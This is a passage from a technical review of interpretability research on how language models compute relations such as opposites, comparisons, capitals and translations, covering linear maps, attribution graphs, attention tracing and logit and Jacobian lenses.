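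This is nearly the opposite of what Xia and Kalita found for word forms, where the matrix works without an offset. But the recombined relations were very similar. Both matrices map countries to cities, and the only other pair in the experiment was an athlete's sport and playing position. A matrix for superlatives might not be interchangeable with one for antonyms, and nobody has reported swapping them. Rohweder and colleagues excluded all relations on adjectives and verbs because a phrase like "tall is known for" makes no sense, so their explanation is untested on superlatives.

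A relation can be linear even if its LRE is poor, because the Jacobian is only one way to find a linear map. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) instead trained a probe to predict, from a sentence's state alone, the probabilities the model would give to each possible answer when asked a question about the sentence. The questions were about the sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth.

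The probe's top answers closely matched the models' on tense and truth at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. LREs came close to the probe only on truth. The comparison isn't quite fair to LREs, because the probe learned from thousands of sentences and the two methods needed different prompts, which biased the models towards certain answers in two cases. Still, it shows that LREs can miss linear structure.

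The probe did well on language and tense from the early layers onwards, while its accuracy on subjectivity and truth peaked in the middle layers of Llama. This fits the idea that middle layers hold more abstract information. But identifying a sentence's tense is different from producing a verb's past tense, and the study did not test any relations between single words.

*All or None* (2024) shows mathematically that, under suitable conditions, if two models give the same probabilities for every next token, a relation is linear in both of them or in neither. This suggests that linearity isn't just an accident of one model's internal representations.

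### A theory of linear recall

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such maps would exist, in which the operand's vector contains all its answers and the feed-forward layer only selects one. In one common account, the feed-forward layer is instead a lookup table with an entry for every fact, so it has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

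A small example shows how the selection works. Let the vector for "Poland" have one block for its capital and one for its language, with invented codes:

$$\text{Poland} = (\underbrace{1, 0, 1}_{\text{Warsaw}},\ \underbrace{0, 1, 1}_{\text{Polish}})$$

If the relation in the prompt is "capital of", it adds −2 to every number in the second block. The feed-forward layer then sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the code for "Warsaw". The same step works for every country, so the layer doesn't need a separate entry for Poland. The selection is nonlinear in general, because it depends on the relation and the operand together. But for a fixed relation, the step keeps one block and deletes the other, which is a linear map. This would explain how a nonlinear model can have a good LRE for each relation.

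Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store $R$ relations for $N$ operands in this way if its vectors have

$$d = 6R \log N + 1$$

dimensions. Doubling the number of operands adds only a fixed number of dimensions. They then trained small models on random facts about 4,096 operands, with up to 16 relations, to see whether training leads to this solution. The models learned all the facts with 128 dimensions. With 16 relations, models whose operand vectors stayed random needed at least 512.

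The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers froze a trained model, invented new facts, and wrote those facts into the operands' vectors. The frozen feed-forward layer retrieved many of them without further training, which a table of the old facts could not have done. When the vectors were too small to hold all the facts, most errors were answers to a different question about the correct operand, much like answering "Polish" when asked for Poland's capital.

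The evidence from real language models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages in five models. The probes worked best at roughly 50–80% of the models' depth. In a second test, on facts from Wikipedia, accuracy peaked at about 75% depth in all three models tested and dipped only slightly in the final layers.

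Those layers are later than the ones in Hernandez and colleagues' table, which are mostly in the first 40% of GPT-J's layers. But the two methods measure different things, since a probe can still find an answer in the operand's state after the attention heads have read it, when an edit would no longer have an effect. The probes' success in later layers is also evidence against the idea that a mode switch erases this information, although the models and facts differed.

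The theory applies to superlatives only by analogy, because it assumes arbitrary facts that a model has to store one by one, and most superlatives follow a rule. A model could store "tallest" in the vector for "tall" or apply the rule when the prompt requires it, and a good LRE is compatible with both.

### Superlatives as comparisons

None of these experiments tests superlatives used to pick out one member of a set, as in "the tallest building in the city". The closest evidence covers only comparisons between two numbers, which don't require a model to identify the buildings in a city or recall their heights.

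Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. On average, the model's total probability for valid years was 82 percentage points higher than for invalid ones. To find the components responsible, the researchers patched in activations from prompts where the war began in 1701, which makes almost any year valid.

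GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, numbered from 0. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 read the start year and copy it to the last position. Feed-forward layers 8 to 11 then do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after 32, and layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years. Layer 8 contributes mainly by passing information to the other three. The model kept 89.5% of its performance when only this circuit received the real start year.

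The comparison takes several neurons, because a single neuron's output varies only in strength. In a simplified version, one neuron becomes active for start years above 30 and lowers the scores of all years before 30, and a second neuron does the same for 60. A start year of 40 activates only the first neuron and a start year of 70 activates both, so the cutoff rises with the start year. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons in layer 10 together roughly compute "greater than".

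The circuit also works for rising prices, but it doesn't represent comparison in general. When the prompt gave the year a war ended and asked when it started, GPT-2 Small used the same circuit and predicted a later year. The circuit would have helped complete "1732 is smaller than 17" with a number above 32, but the model used other components and repeated 32. So a model with a mechanism for "larger" can't necessarily use it for "smaller", even though the two relations are opposites.

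Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied the same task with *cross-layer transcoders*. These networks learn features to replace the feed-forward layers, and each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. For a war that began in 1711, the feature that most influenced the answer "18" was in layer 8. It raised the scores of large numbers, mostly regardless of the start year. Other features worked only for a narrow range of start years, and one was active only for 11. This looks more like a collection of special cases than the smoother pattern in Hanna and colleagues' neurons.

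One feature promoted even numbers after an odd start year. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as at "and" in "pros and cons" or "or" in "right or wrong". The antonym feature in Gemma-1 2B behaves similarly, so GPT-2 Small may treat odd and even numbers as a kind of opposite. But Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt and did not switch this one off or on, so its role in producing opposites is unknown.

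Larger models don't all compare numbers in the same way. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?", which all of them answered correctly at least 98% of the time. The researchers looked for the first layer at which the two main directions of variation in the states separated true comparisons from false ones. They also patched attention heads to see which ones changed the answer. Counting layers from 0, they found:

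| Model | Where the signal appears | Depth | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | layer 24 of 36 | 67% | two heads |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 18 of 28 | 64% | one head |
| Qwen3-1.7B | layer 17 of 28 | 61% | two heads |
| Qwen3-4B | layer 22 of 36 | 61% | one head |
| Gemma 2 9B | from about layer 18 of 42 | 43% | spread out |
| Llama 3 8B | by layer 13 of 32 | 41% | spread out |

In the Qwen models, adding or subtracting the signal at these heads shifted the answer toward "Yes" or "No" and often reversed it. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was already present before the most influential heads, so those heads seem to strengthen it rather than create it. The difference in depth may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the analysis would have missed any signal outside the two main directions in the earlier layers of the Qwen models.

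It is also unclear whether the signal means "greater than". In the prompt pairs used to find it, the correct answer was "Yes" whenever the first number was greater and "No" otherwise, so the heads might be writing the answer "Yes" rather than the result of the comparison. Questions with "<" would distinguish these possibilities, because "Yes" would then be correct when the first number is smaller. Bhardia and colleagues leave comparisons of objects by size or weight to future work.

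## The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Studies of function vectors, antonym heads and linear maps each cover one part of how a model produces an opposite. Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace the whole process in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found separate groups of features for the relation (opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. Their method missed part of the step in which the model uses the relation to turn "small" into "large". Four months later, Anthropic researchers partly filled this gap with a method for tracing attention.

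### How to build an attribution graph

The method begins with a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), the kind of network that Goodfire used to study the greater-than task, which imitates the feed-forward layers with features that people can label. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. The activations of the features in layer $\ell$ are

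$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the state and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Because features also write to later layers, the imitation of layer $\ell$'s output adds up contributions from every layer so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, and also penalizes active features. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only on the order of a hundred are active at any token. Letting each feature write to many layers keeps the circuits small. If a model makes the same update several layers in a row, as GPT-2 Medium seems to do for capitals, one feature can represent all of those updates.

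The imitation is far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer test model with their largest CLT for it. The top token stayed the same on only 50% of prompts, although they had left out prompts on which the original model was very confident. To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the imitation for that prompt:

1. They run the real model and record which features are active.
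2. They add an *error node* at each layer and position, which supplies the difference between the real feed-forward output and the CLT's version.
3. They freeze every head's attention weights, and the factors used in normalization, at their values from this run.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output logits. These contributions form the *attribution graph*.
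5. They prune the graph, typically removing about nine in ten nodes at the cost of 20% of the behaviour it explains.
6. They group features with similar meanings and roles by hand into *supernodes*.
7. They change these groups of features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The contribution from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

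$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Step 3 makes these contributions linear, so they add up. Suppose a "say large" feature receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "small" feature, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from a feature for size in general, and −0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 3.1, and it becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. Researchers can't trace the −0.4 any further, because error nodes have no incoming connections and no meaning to label.

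The graph describes the corrected imitation, which is guaranteed to produce the right output but may compute it differently from the real model. Step 7 is meant to test whether the two differ, but the researchers hold the changed features at their new values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects.

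### From "small" to "large" in three languages

The three prompts have the same meaning and layout. The French one is 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', and the model has to give the opposite right after the last quotation mark.

At the word "small" (or "petit", or "小"), early features represent its size-related meaning. At the last token, features in the first few layers represent the language by marking, for example, an opening quotation mark in French or the beginning of a Chinese document. Antonym features, which are generally active just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective, become active there in the middle layers. They are followed by "say large" features, which are active in many languages. Together, the "say large" and language features activate features for a particular output, such as "large" in Chinese, which raise the logit of the right word.

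The model takes an extra step in French because "contraire" consists of several tokens, which it must combine before it can activate the multilingual features for opposites. The French graph also contains a weaker group of features that resembles a category-induction head, since it predicts a size without distinguishing between small and large.

Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in all three languages without having much influence on the answer in each, so counting active features overstates how similar the three circuits are.

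The "say large" features often directly raise the scores of the English words "large" and "big", while French and Chinese answers depend more on the language-specific output features. The features for an English quotation mark raise the score of "large" indirectly, by suppressing features that would lower it in English. Their strongest suppressive connection is to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use multilingual features, with English as the default output.

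### Swapping the relation, the operand and the language

If these groups do what their labels suggest, a researcher should be able to change any one of them without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with three swaps, and all three changed the output as predicted.

| Swap | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym → synonym | last token, middle layers | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
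| Small → hot | "small", early layers | an opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| One language → another | last token, first few layers | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

For the first swap, the researchers took synonym features from the English prompt 'A synonym of "small" is "', where these features appear at the same depth as the antonym features. They then inhibited the antonym features and activated the synonym features in all three languages. The "say large" features became less active, as expected from the graph. Features earlier in the circuit stayed the same, but this is not further evidence, because a change in a middle layer can't affect the layers before it.

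For the synonym swap, the researchers raised the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, a strength they describe as unnatural. The output switched at about four times that activation, and this crossover point was similar in English, French and Chinese, which is good evidence that all three prompts use the same mechanism. The need for such strong activation suggests that other parts of the model also carry the request for an opposite, or that the inserted features don't reach everything that normally responds to a request for a synonym.

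Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the two groups of features can be understood as function vectors for antonyms and synonyms. Although the relations are opposed, their vectors don't point in opposite directions. The input patterns of the antonym and synonym features all have positive inner products with one another, and the lowest inner product between their output vectors is only slightly negative. Reversing the antonym features is therefore not the same as adding the synonym features. The positive overlap makes sense because both groups respond to a request for a word related to a recent adjective.

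The "hot" features used in the operand swap also came from an English prompt. Many features are active simply on the words "small" and "hot", but the researchers chose those for size and temperature, which had the most influence in the graphs. The result fits the idea that a model represents a word partly by the scale it belongs to and its place on that scale.

The swaps are stronger evidence that the antonym circuit works across languages than that it works across prompt formats. Every prompt puts the operand in quotation marks and names the relation in a sentence. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from word pairs were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions, so an antonym feature found with a quoted English sentence may not be the one that matters in a prompt like "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:".

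### How the request for an opposite directs attention

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provide satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only the successes. Even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The antonym circuit is missing the connection between the antonym features and "large". They believe that the antonym features act mainly by changing where attention heads read, which step 3 of the method freezes.

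Suppose an attention head would add 5 to the "say large" features if it put all its attention on "small". With the antonym features active, it puts a weight of 0.6 on "small" and adds 3. Without them, the weight would fall to 0.1 and the head would add 0.5. The graph keeps the weight fixed at 0.6 regardless of the antonym features, so it leaves out this effect of the antonym features on "say large". It includes connections from "small" to "large", but it doesn't show why the head attends to "small".

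Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by breaking each attention score down into pairs of features. Before the softmax, and leaving out scaling, the score is a product of the vector at the current position (the query side) and the vector at the position a head might read from (the key side). If each vector is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

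$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} q_a\, W_{QK}\, k_b^{\top}$$

Here $q_a$ and $k_b$ are the parts of $x_i$ and $x_j$ from individual features, plus a bias and an error term on each side. A large term for "opposite" on the query side and "adjective" on the key side would mean the head attends to an adjective when the task is to give an opposite. A second calculation divides each connection between features among the heads that carry it. A head's share depends on its attention weight and on how strongly its OV matrix converts the source feature into the target.

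CLTs make that division impractical because two features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connected only features in neighbouring layers. Several heads in the same layer can share a connection, but no connection runs through a chain of heads. With this method, however, connections through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt studied.

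On the French prompt, a limited group of heads carried the connections from "small" to "large". When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to predict "large" in French, and instead repeated "petit" ("small") or gave words such as "peu" ("little") and "faible" ("weak"). Inhibiting the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the model combines at least two mechanisms to direct these heads.

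This is the best evidence so far that a production model uses something like antonym heads. A head's OV matrix turns "small" into "large", and the request for an opposite helps determine whether the head reads from "small". The circuit also shows how a relation in the middle layers can have a large effect without containing any information about the answer.

The experiment also makes the antonym-to-synonym swap harder to interpret. If a model tends to repeat the operand or give a near-synonym when it loses the "opposite" signal, part of the swap's effect may come from removing antonym features rather than adding synonym features. The other two swaps don't have this problem, because nothing in the original prompt suggests "hot" or another language.

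### Other ways to explain attention

Kamath and colleagues found heads that handle a different kind of opposition when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't, as with "red". Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, the matrix that determines where a head attends, are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. In an antonym head, the negative eigenvalues are instead in the matrix that determines its output.

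Their method still requires a lot of work by hand. A head's attention to one position depends on the scores of the others, so it may read from "petit" partly because something lowers the scores of the other words. Researchers have to look for such effects themselves. Heads also compensate for one another. To stop the model from repeating a name, the researchers had to change 3–10% of all heads, but when they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

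Another approach is to train a model to use attention more sparingly, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports doing with GPT-2. In one attribution graph, five heads accounted for 80% of the influence between features, compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. Across ten graphs, including some for the greater-than task, accounting for 90% of the influence took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. However, these simpler explanations describe the retrained model, and attention may work differently in the original.

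*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space where an attention head compares queries and keys into small, interpretable parts, without changing the model. A head gives a position a high score when features of the query and the key align in one of these parts. Applied to an antonym head, this method could show whether the request for an opposite and the search for an adjective use the same part.

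### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The graph for a different relation had no such gap. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then activate "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that doesn't go through "Texas".

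Interventions on the main route had the expected effects. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features made the "Texas" features less active but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the "Texas" features mostly unchanged. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". Swapping in places that aren't US states required a stronger intervention in some cases, so the circuit may be partly specialized for states.

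This circuit probably differs from the antonym circuit because capitals form a category and opposites don't. A model can raise the scores of all capitals and let "Texas" select one, much as GPT-2 Medium's feed-forward update does for countries. The graph can show this because features add directly to one another's input. A "say an opposite" feature would have no fixed set of words to promote, so it would have to make some other component act on "small", for example by redirecting an attention head.

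### Replications in open-weight models

The Dallas circuit also appears in smaller models. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released open software for attribution graphs and found a "Texas" step in the 26-layer Gemma-2 2B. When they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and the "California" features by 10 in layers 16 to 21, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

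The researchers also gave the model the beginning of a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. When they reversed the Spanish features, the model continued in English, still about basketball. This fits the idea that English is the default output language, though it is a single example.

Arora and colleagues reproduced the Dallas circuit with ordinary neurons in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same kinds of groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing a group's strength changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23, counting from 0, was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

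The antonym circuit has been harder to reproduce in full. Arora and colleagues traced how a model answered 54 questions, which asked for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages. They looked for neurons whose contributions distinguished one language, word or scale (size, speed or temperature) from the others. Hundreds of neurons distinguished languages, and these appeared at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers. Tens distinguished words and scales, and those for words were in the early and middle layers. Examples include a neuron for "hot" in layer 16, one for temperature in layer 14 and one for Chinese output in layer 31.

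The operand and the language have clear counterparts in Llama, but no single neuron represented "antonym" on every question, and none controlled the output language by itself. The relation could be spread over several neurons, or different neurons could represent it in different languages. The method may also be partly responsible. Like Anthropic's original graphs, it freezes attention weights, so it would understate the effect of a neuron that acts mainly by changing where an attention head attends. It did find a neuron for capitals, where the relation seems to work by adding to the scores of possible answers.

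Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and built CLTs for them. When the prompt asked for the opposite of "men", they found early features, active at the quotation mark, that indicate the output language, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features were not consistently present on other kinds of prompt. They may be specific to prompts with quoted words, and the model may normally get the language from other cues.

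In a review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organizations report that replications on small models reproduced many of the original findings. When they wrote it, nobody had reproduced the attention-tracing extension on an open model. They describe an attribution graph as an "execution trace", which shows how a model handled one prompt, not the general procedure it follows. Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in three languages therefore doesn't show whether it handles "true" or "alive" the same way. In many graphs, error nodes also account for so much of the activity that researchers can't follow the important connections.

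Transcoders can also split a geometric structure into separate features. Other researchers have found that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation, but attribution graphs of addition show features for particular combinations of digits. Something similar could happen with opposites. If "small" and "large" are two ends of one axis and an attention head flips the sign, a graph could show a "small" feature activating a separate "large" feature without showing the axis that connects them.

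## How later layers turn the result into a word

To give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, a model has to apply the same relation to the same operand but output a different word. Comparing languages therefore helps to separate applying a relation from choosing a token. If late layers only choose the word, a prompt and its translation should produce similar states in the middle of the model and different ones near the end, and changing a late component should change the language of the answer but not its meaning. The failure of function vectors in late layers is consistent with this, but it has other possible explanations.

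### Shared features by depth

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one:

$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If 60 features are active in the English version, 50 in the French one and 30 in both, the overlap is 30 of the 80 features active in either version, or 0.375. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations shared few features in the first and last layers and many more in the middle ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

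This measure counts a feature even if the model uses it at different points in the two versions, or doesn't use it for its prediction. But comparing hidden states directly, without learned features, shows a similar pattern. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared the hidden states of LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. The states for different languages started in separate regions, moved together towards the middle layers and separated again at the end. Those for Japanese and Korean never fully joined the others.

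Harrasse and colleagues tested whether this pattern depends on English. They trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and scored each transcoder feature by how evenly it was active across languages:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is language $l$'s share of the sequences that activate feature $f$. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, one active in a single language scores 0, and one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43. The average score, weighted by how often features are active, was highest in the middle layers for every mixture of languages. A model trained without English, on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. The pattern was missing in a four-layer model, so it may require a minimum depth.

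Shared features therefore don't require English in the training data. The score only measures how often each feature is active in each language, so it can't show whether the shared features of an English-dominated model are closer to English than to other languages.

### English or a neutral representation

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 on prompts such as a translation from French to Chinese. In the middle layers, the English version of the answer was more probable than the Chinese one, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer. They proposed that the middle layers represent concepts in a space closer to English than to other languages. They did not conclude that the model literally translates into English.

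*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes the resulting dispute as being over whether models use a language-neutral concept space or one centred on their main training language. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) says that Llama 2's training data was 89% English, and reports work in which models trained or adapted for Japanese default to their dominant training language instead of English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that 52.6% of the top words decoded from an audio model's middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese, even though the recordings and prompts were all in English. English may be the usual intermediate language in models trained mostly on English, but it is not universal.

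A lens may also exaggerate the role of English. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) includes a review by Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models. Nanda points out that the output vectors for "big" and 大 are probably similar, and that the English one may simply be longer. Leaving out normalization, a token's logit is

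$$h \cdot w = \lVert h \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $w$ is the token's output vector and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the state $h$. Suppose the cosine is 0.50 for "big" and 0.55 for 大, but the vector for "big" has a length of 1.2 and the one for 大 a length of 1. "Big" gets the higher logit (0.60 against 0.55 times the length of $h$), although the state points more towards the Chinese word.

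Overlap between the vectors could also partly explain why replacing English "big" with "long" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a Chinese answer from 大 to 长. If the English and Chinese vectors are similar, the edit directly removes some of 大 and adds some of 长. Nanda still thinks the results suggest that the model uses English by default, and got similar multilingual results both when reading and when changing the states of Qwen 3.6 27B.

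Which language the hidden states seem closest to could depend on the method used to read them. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) tests whether different probes agree about the language of the same hidden states. The evidence that models share representations between languages is stronger than the evidence about which language those representations are closest to, because the first claim doesn't depend on decoding them into words.

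### What late components do to the scores

The model must then turn the shared representation into a word in the right language. Harrasse and colleagues found that this depends mainly on a small set of features in the final layers that are active on a large share of the text in one language. These features depend on language information already present in the early layers. By changing them, the researchers could suppress one language and substitute another. The model seems to identify the language early and use that information in later layers, which fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that they could swap the language in Claude 3.5 Haiku by intervening in the first few layers.

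*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes features that combine a concept with a language. One responds to the idea of water in several languages and to common French words such as "avec" and "dans", and it raises the score of "eau", the French word for water. Two others do the same for love ("amour") and game ("jeu"). Such a feature needs no information about whether "water" came from a definition, a translation or a relation. These are only three examples, and the researchers inferred the features' functions from the model's weights.

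Late components can promote a word, suppress its competitors, or change the model's confidence without changing the ranking of candidate words. The table shows invented logits for a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit". Each step starts from the previous step's result.

| Step | Logits: "grand", "big", "petit" | P("grand") | P("big") | P("petit") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8, 9, 7 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
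| Promote "grand" by 3 | 11, 9, 7 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Suppress "big" by 2 | 11, 7, 7 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Halve all logits | 5.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 79% | 11% | 11% |

Later layers can lower the model's confidence through the final normalization, which divides the final state by its length. If a component adds a vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, the state gets longer and every logit shrinks by the same factor. Removing that vector makes the model more confident.

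Late layers can also reduce confidence in the leading word, as they do in Chinchilla 7B and, during the saturation stage, in GPT-2 Small.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied the division of labour by deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones. Without any retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. From these and other experiments on eight models, they proposed four *stages of inference*:

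| Stage | What happens | Possible role in "The opposite of small is" |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | The model combines neighbouring tokens into words and phrases | Recognize "opposite of" as a unit |
| Feature engineering | Layers gradually refine features for the task and the things mentioned | Represent "opposite" and "small" |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway, specialized components align the state with the vocabulary | Raise "big" and "large" |
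| Residual sharpening | The last layer removes obsolete features that add noise | Settle the scores of the candidates |

The last column applies the stages to opposites, which Lad and colleagues did not test. Harrasse and colleagues found something like the first stage in their own models. Their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the layers up to layer 3 put the fragments back together.

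A layer may matter for relations even if a model still predicts text well without it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting any single layer except the first barely worsened a model's predictions on average. But few words in ordinary text are opposites of an earlier word, so deleting a layer that is essential for antonyms could have little effect on that average. A layer can also be dispensable because neighbouring layers perform the same function, as seems to happen for capitals in the late feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Medium.

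A state can also line up with the vocabulary without determining the output word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens starts to give useful readings at about 60% of the model's depth, but these include intermediate results that the model never outputs, such as "Mars" when it answers a question with "red".

### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens assumes that a direction in a middle layer has the same meaning as in the last one. The *Jacobian lens*, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, replaces that assumption with a measurement of what the later layers do. A small change to the state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, changes the final states at that position and later ones. The researchers calculated the rates of change and averaged them over positions and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each:

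$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then treat it as a final state:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If states had only two numbers and the later layers swapped them on average, a middle-layer state of (3, 0) would have the effect of a final state of (0, 3). The logit lens would give the wrong word because it would use the direction (3, 0), while the Jacobian lens would use (0, 3).

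Hernandez and colleagues also averaged Jacobians to build their linear maps, but they used a separate set of prompts for each relation. The Jacobian lens averages over general text, so it finds what a state tends to make the model output at some point, rather than what the state contributes to one relation. When applying the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped the calculation one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. They suggest that the last layer specializes in calibrating next-token predictions and contains less meaning.

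On the Chinese antonym prompt, the lens shows "opposite" first, then "big" or "large", and then the Chinese answer, with "Chinese" also appearing along the way. This is close to the sequence of relation, result and word that the claim about middle layers predicts. The *tuned lens*, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, tends to skip such intermediate words and show the output early. In tests on six kinds of prompt, the Jacobian lens found known intermediate words more reliably than either of the other lenses. But the Jacobian lens can only name concepts that have a single token, and the order of its readings doesn't prove that one step causes the next.

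### Where the workspace begins and ends

The researchers call the content this lens can read the *J-space*. At each layer, it consists of the states that can be built from a small number of the lens's word vectors, typically up to 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's states. The researchers argue that it acts as a *workspace*, a shared format that many parts of the model write to and read from.

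The workspace appears to span about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In earlier layers, the readings are mostly noise. Within the workspace, the top word often stays the same across neighbouring positions, as expected of a topic or a task. In the last few layers, the top word changes from position to position and usually matches the next token.

The method itself produces part of this late change. In layers nearer the end, the lens's output gets closer to the model's own output, so its agreement with the next token has to rise. The researchers also sampled only 25 layers, which makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found two or three overlapping bands rather than a single workspace.

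A test without the lens gives better evidence for the lower boundary. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". As they changed the proportions, the state in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

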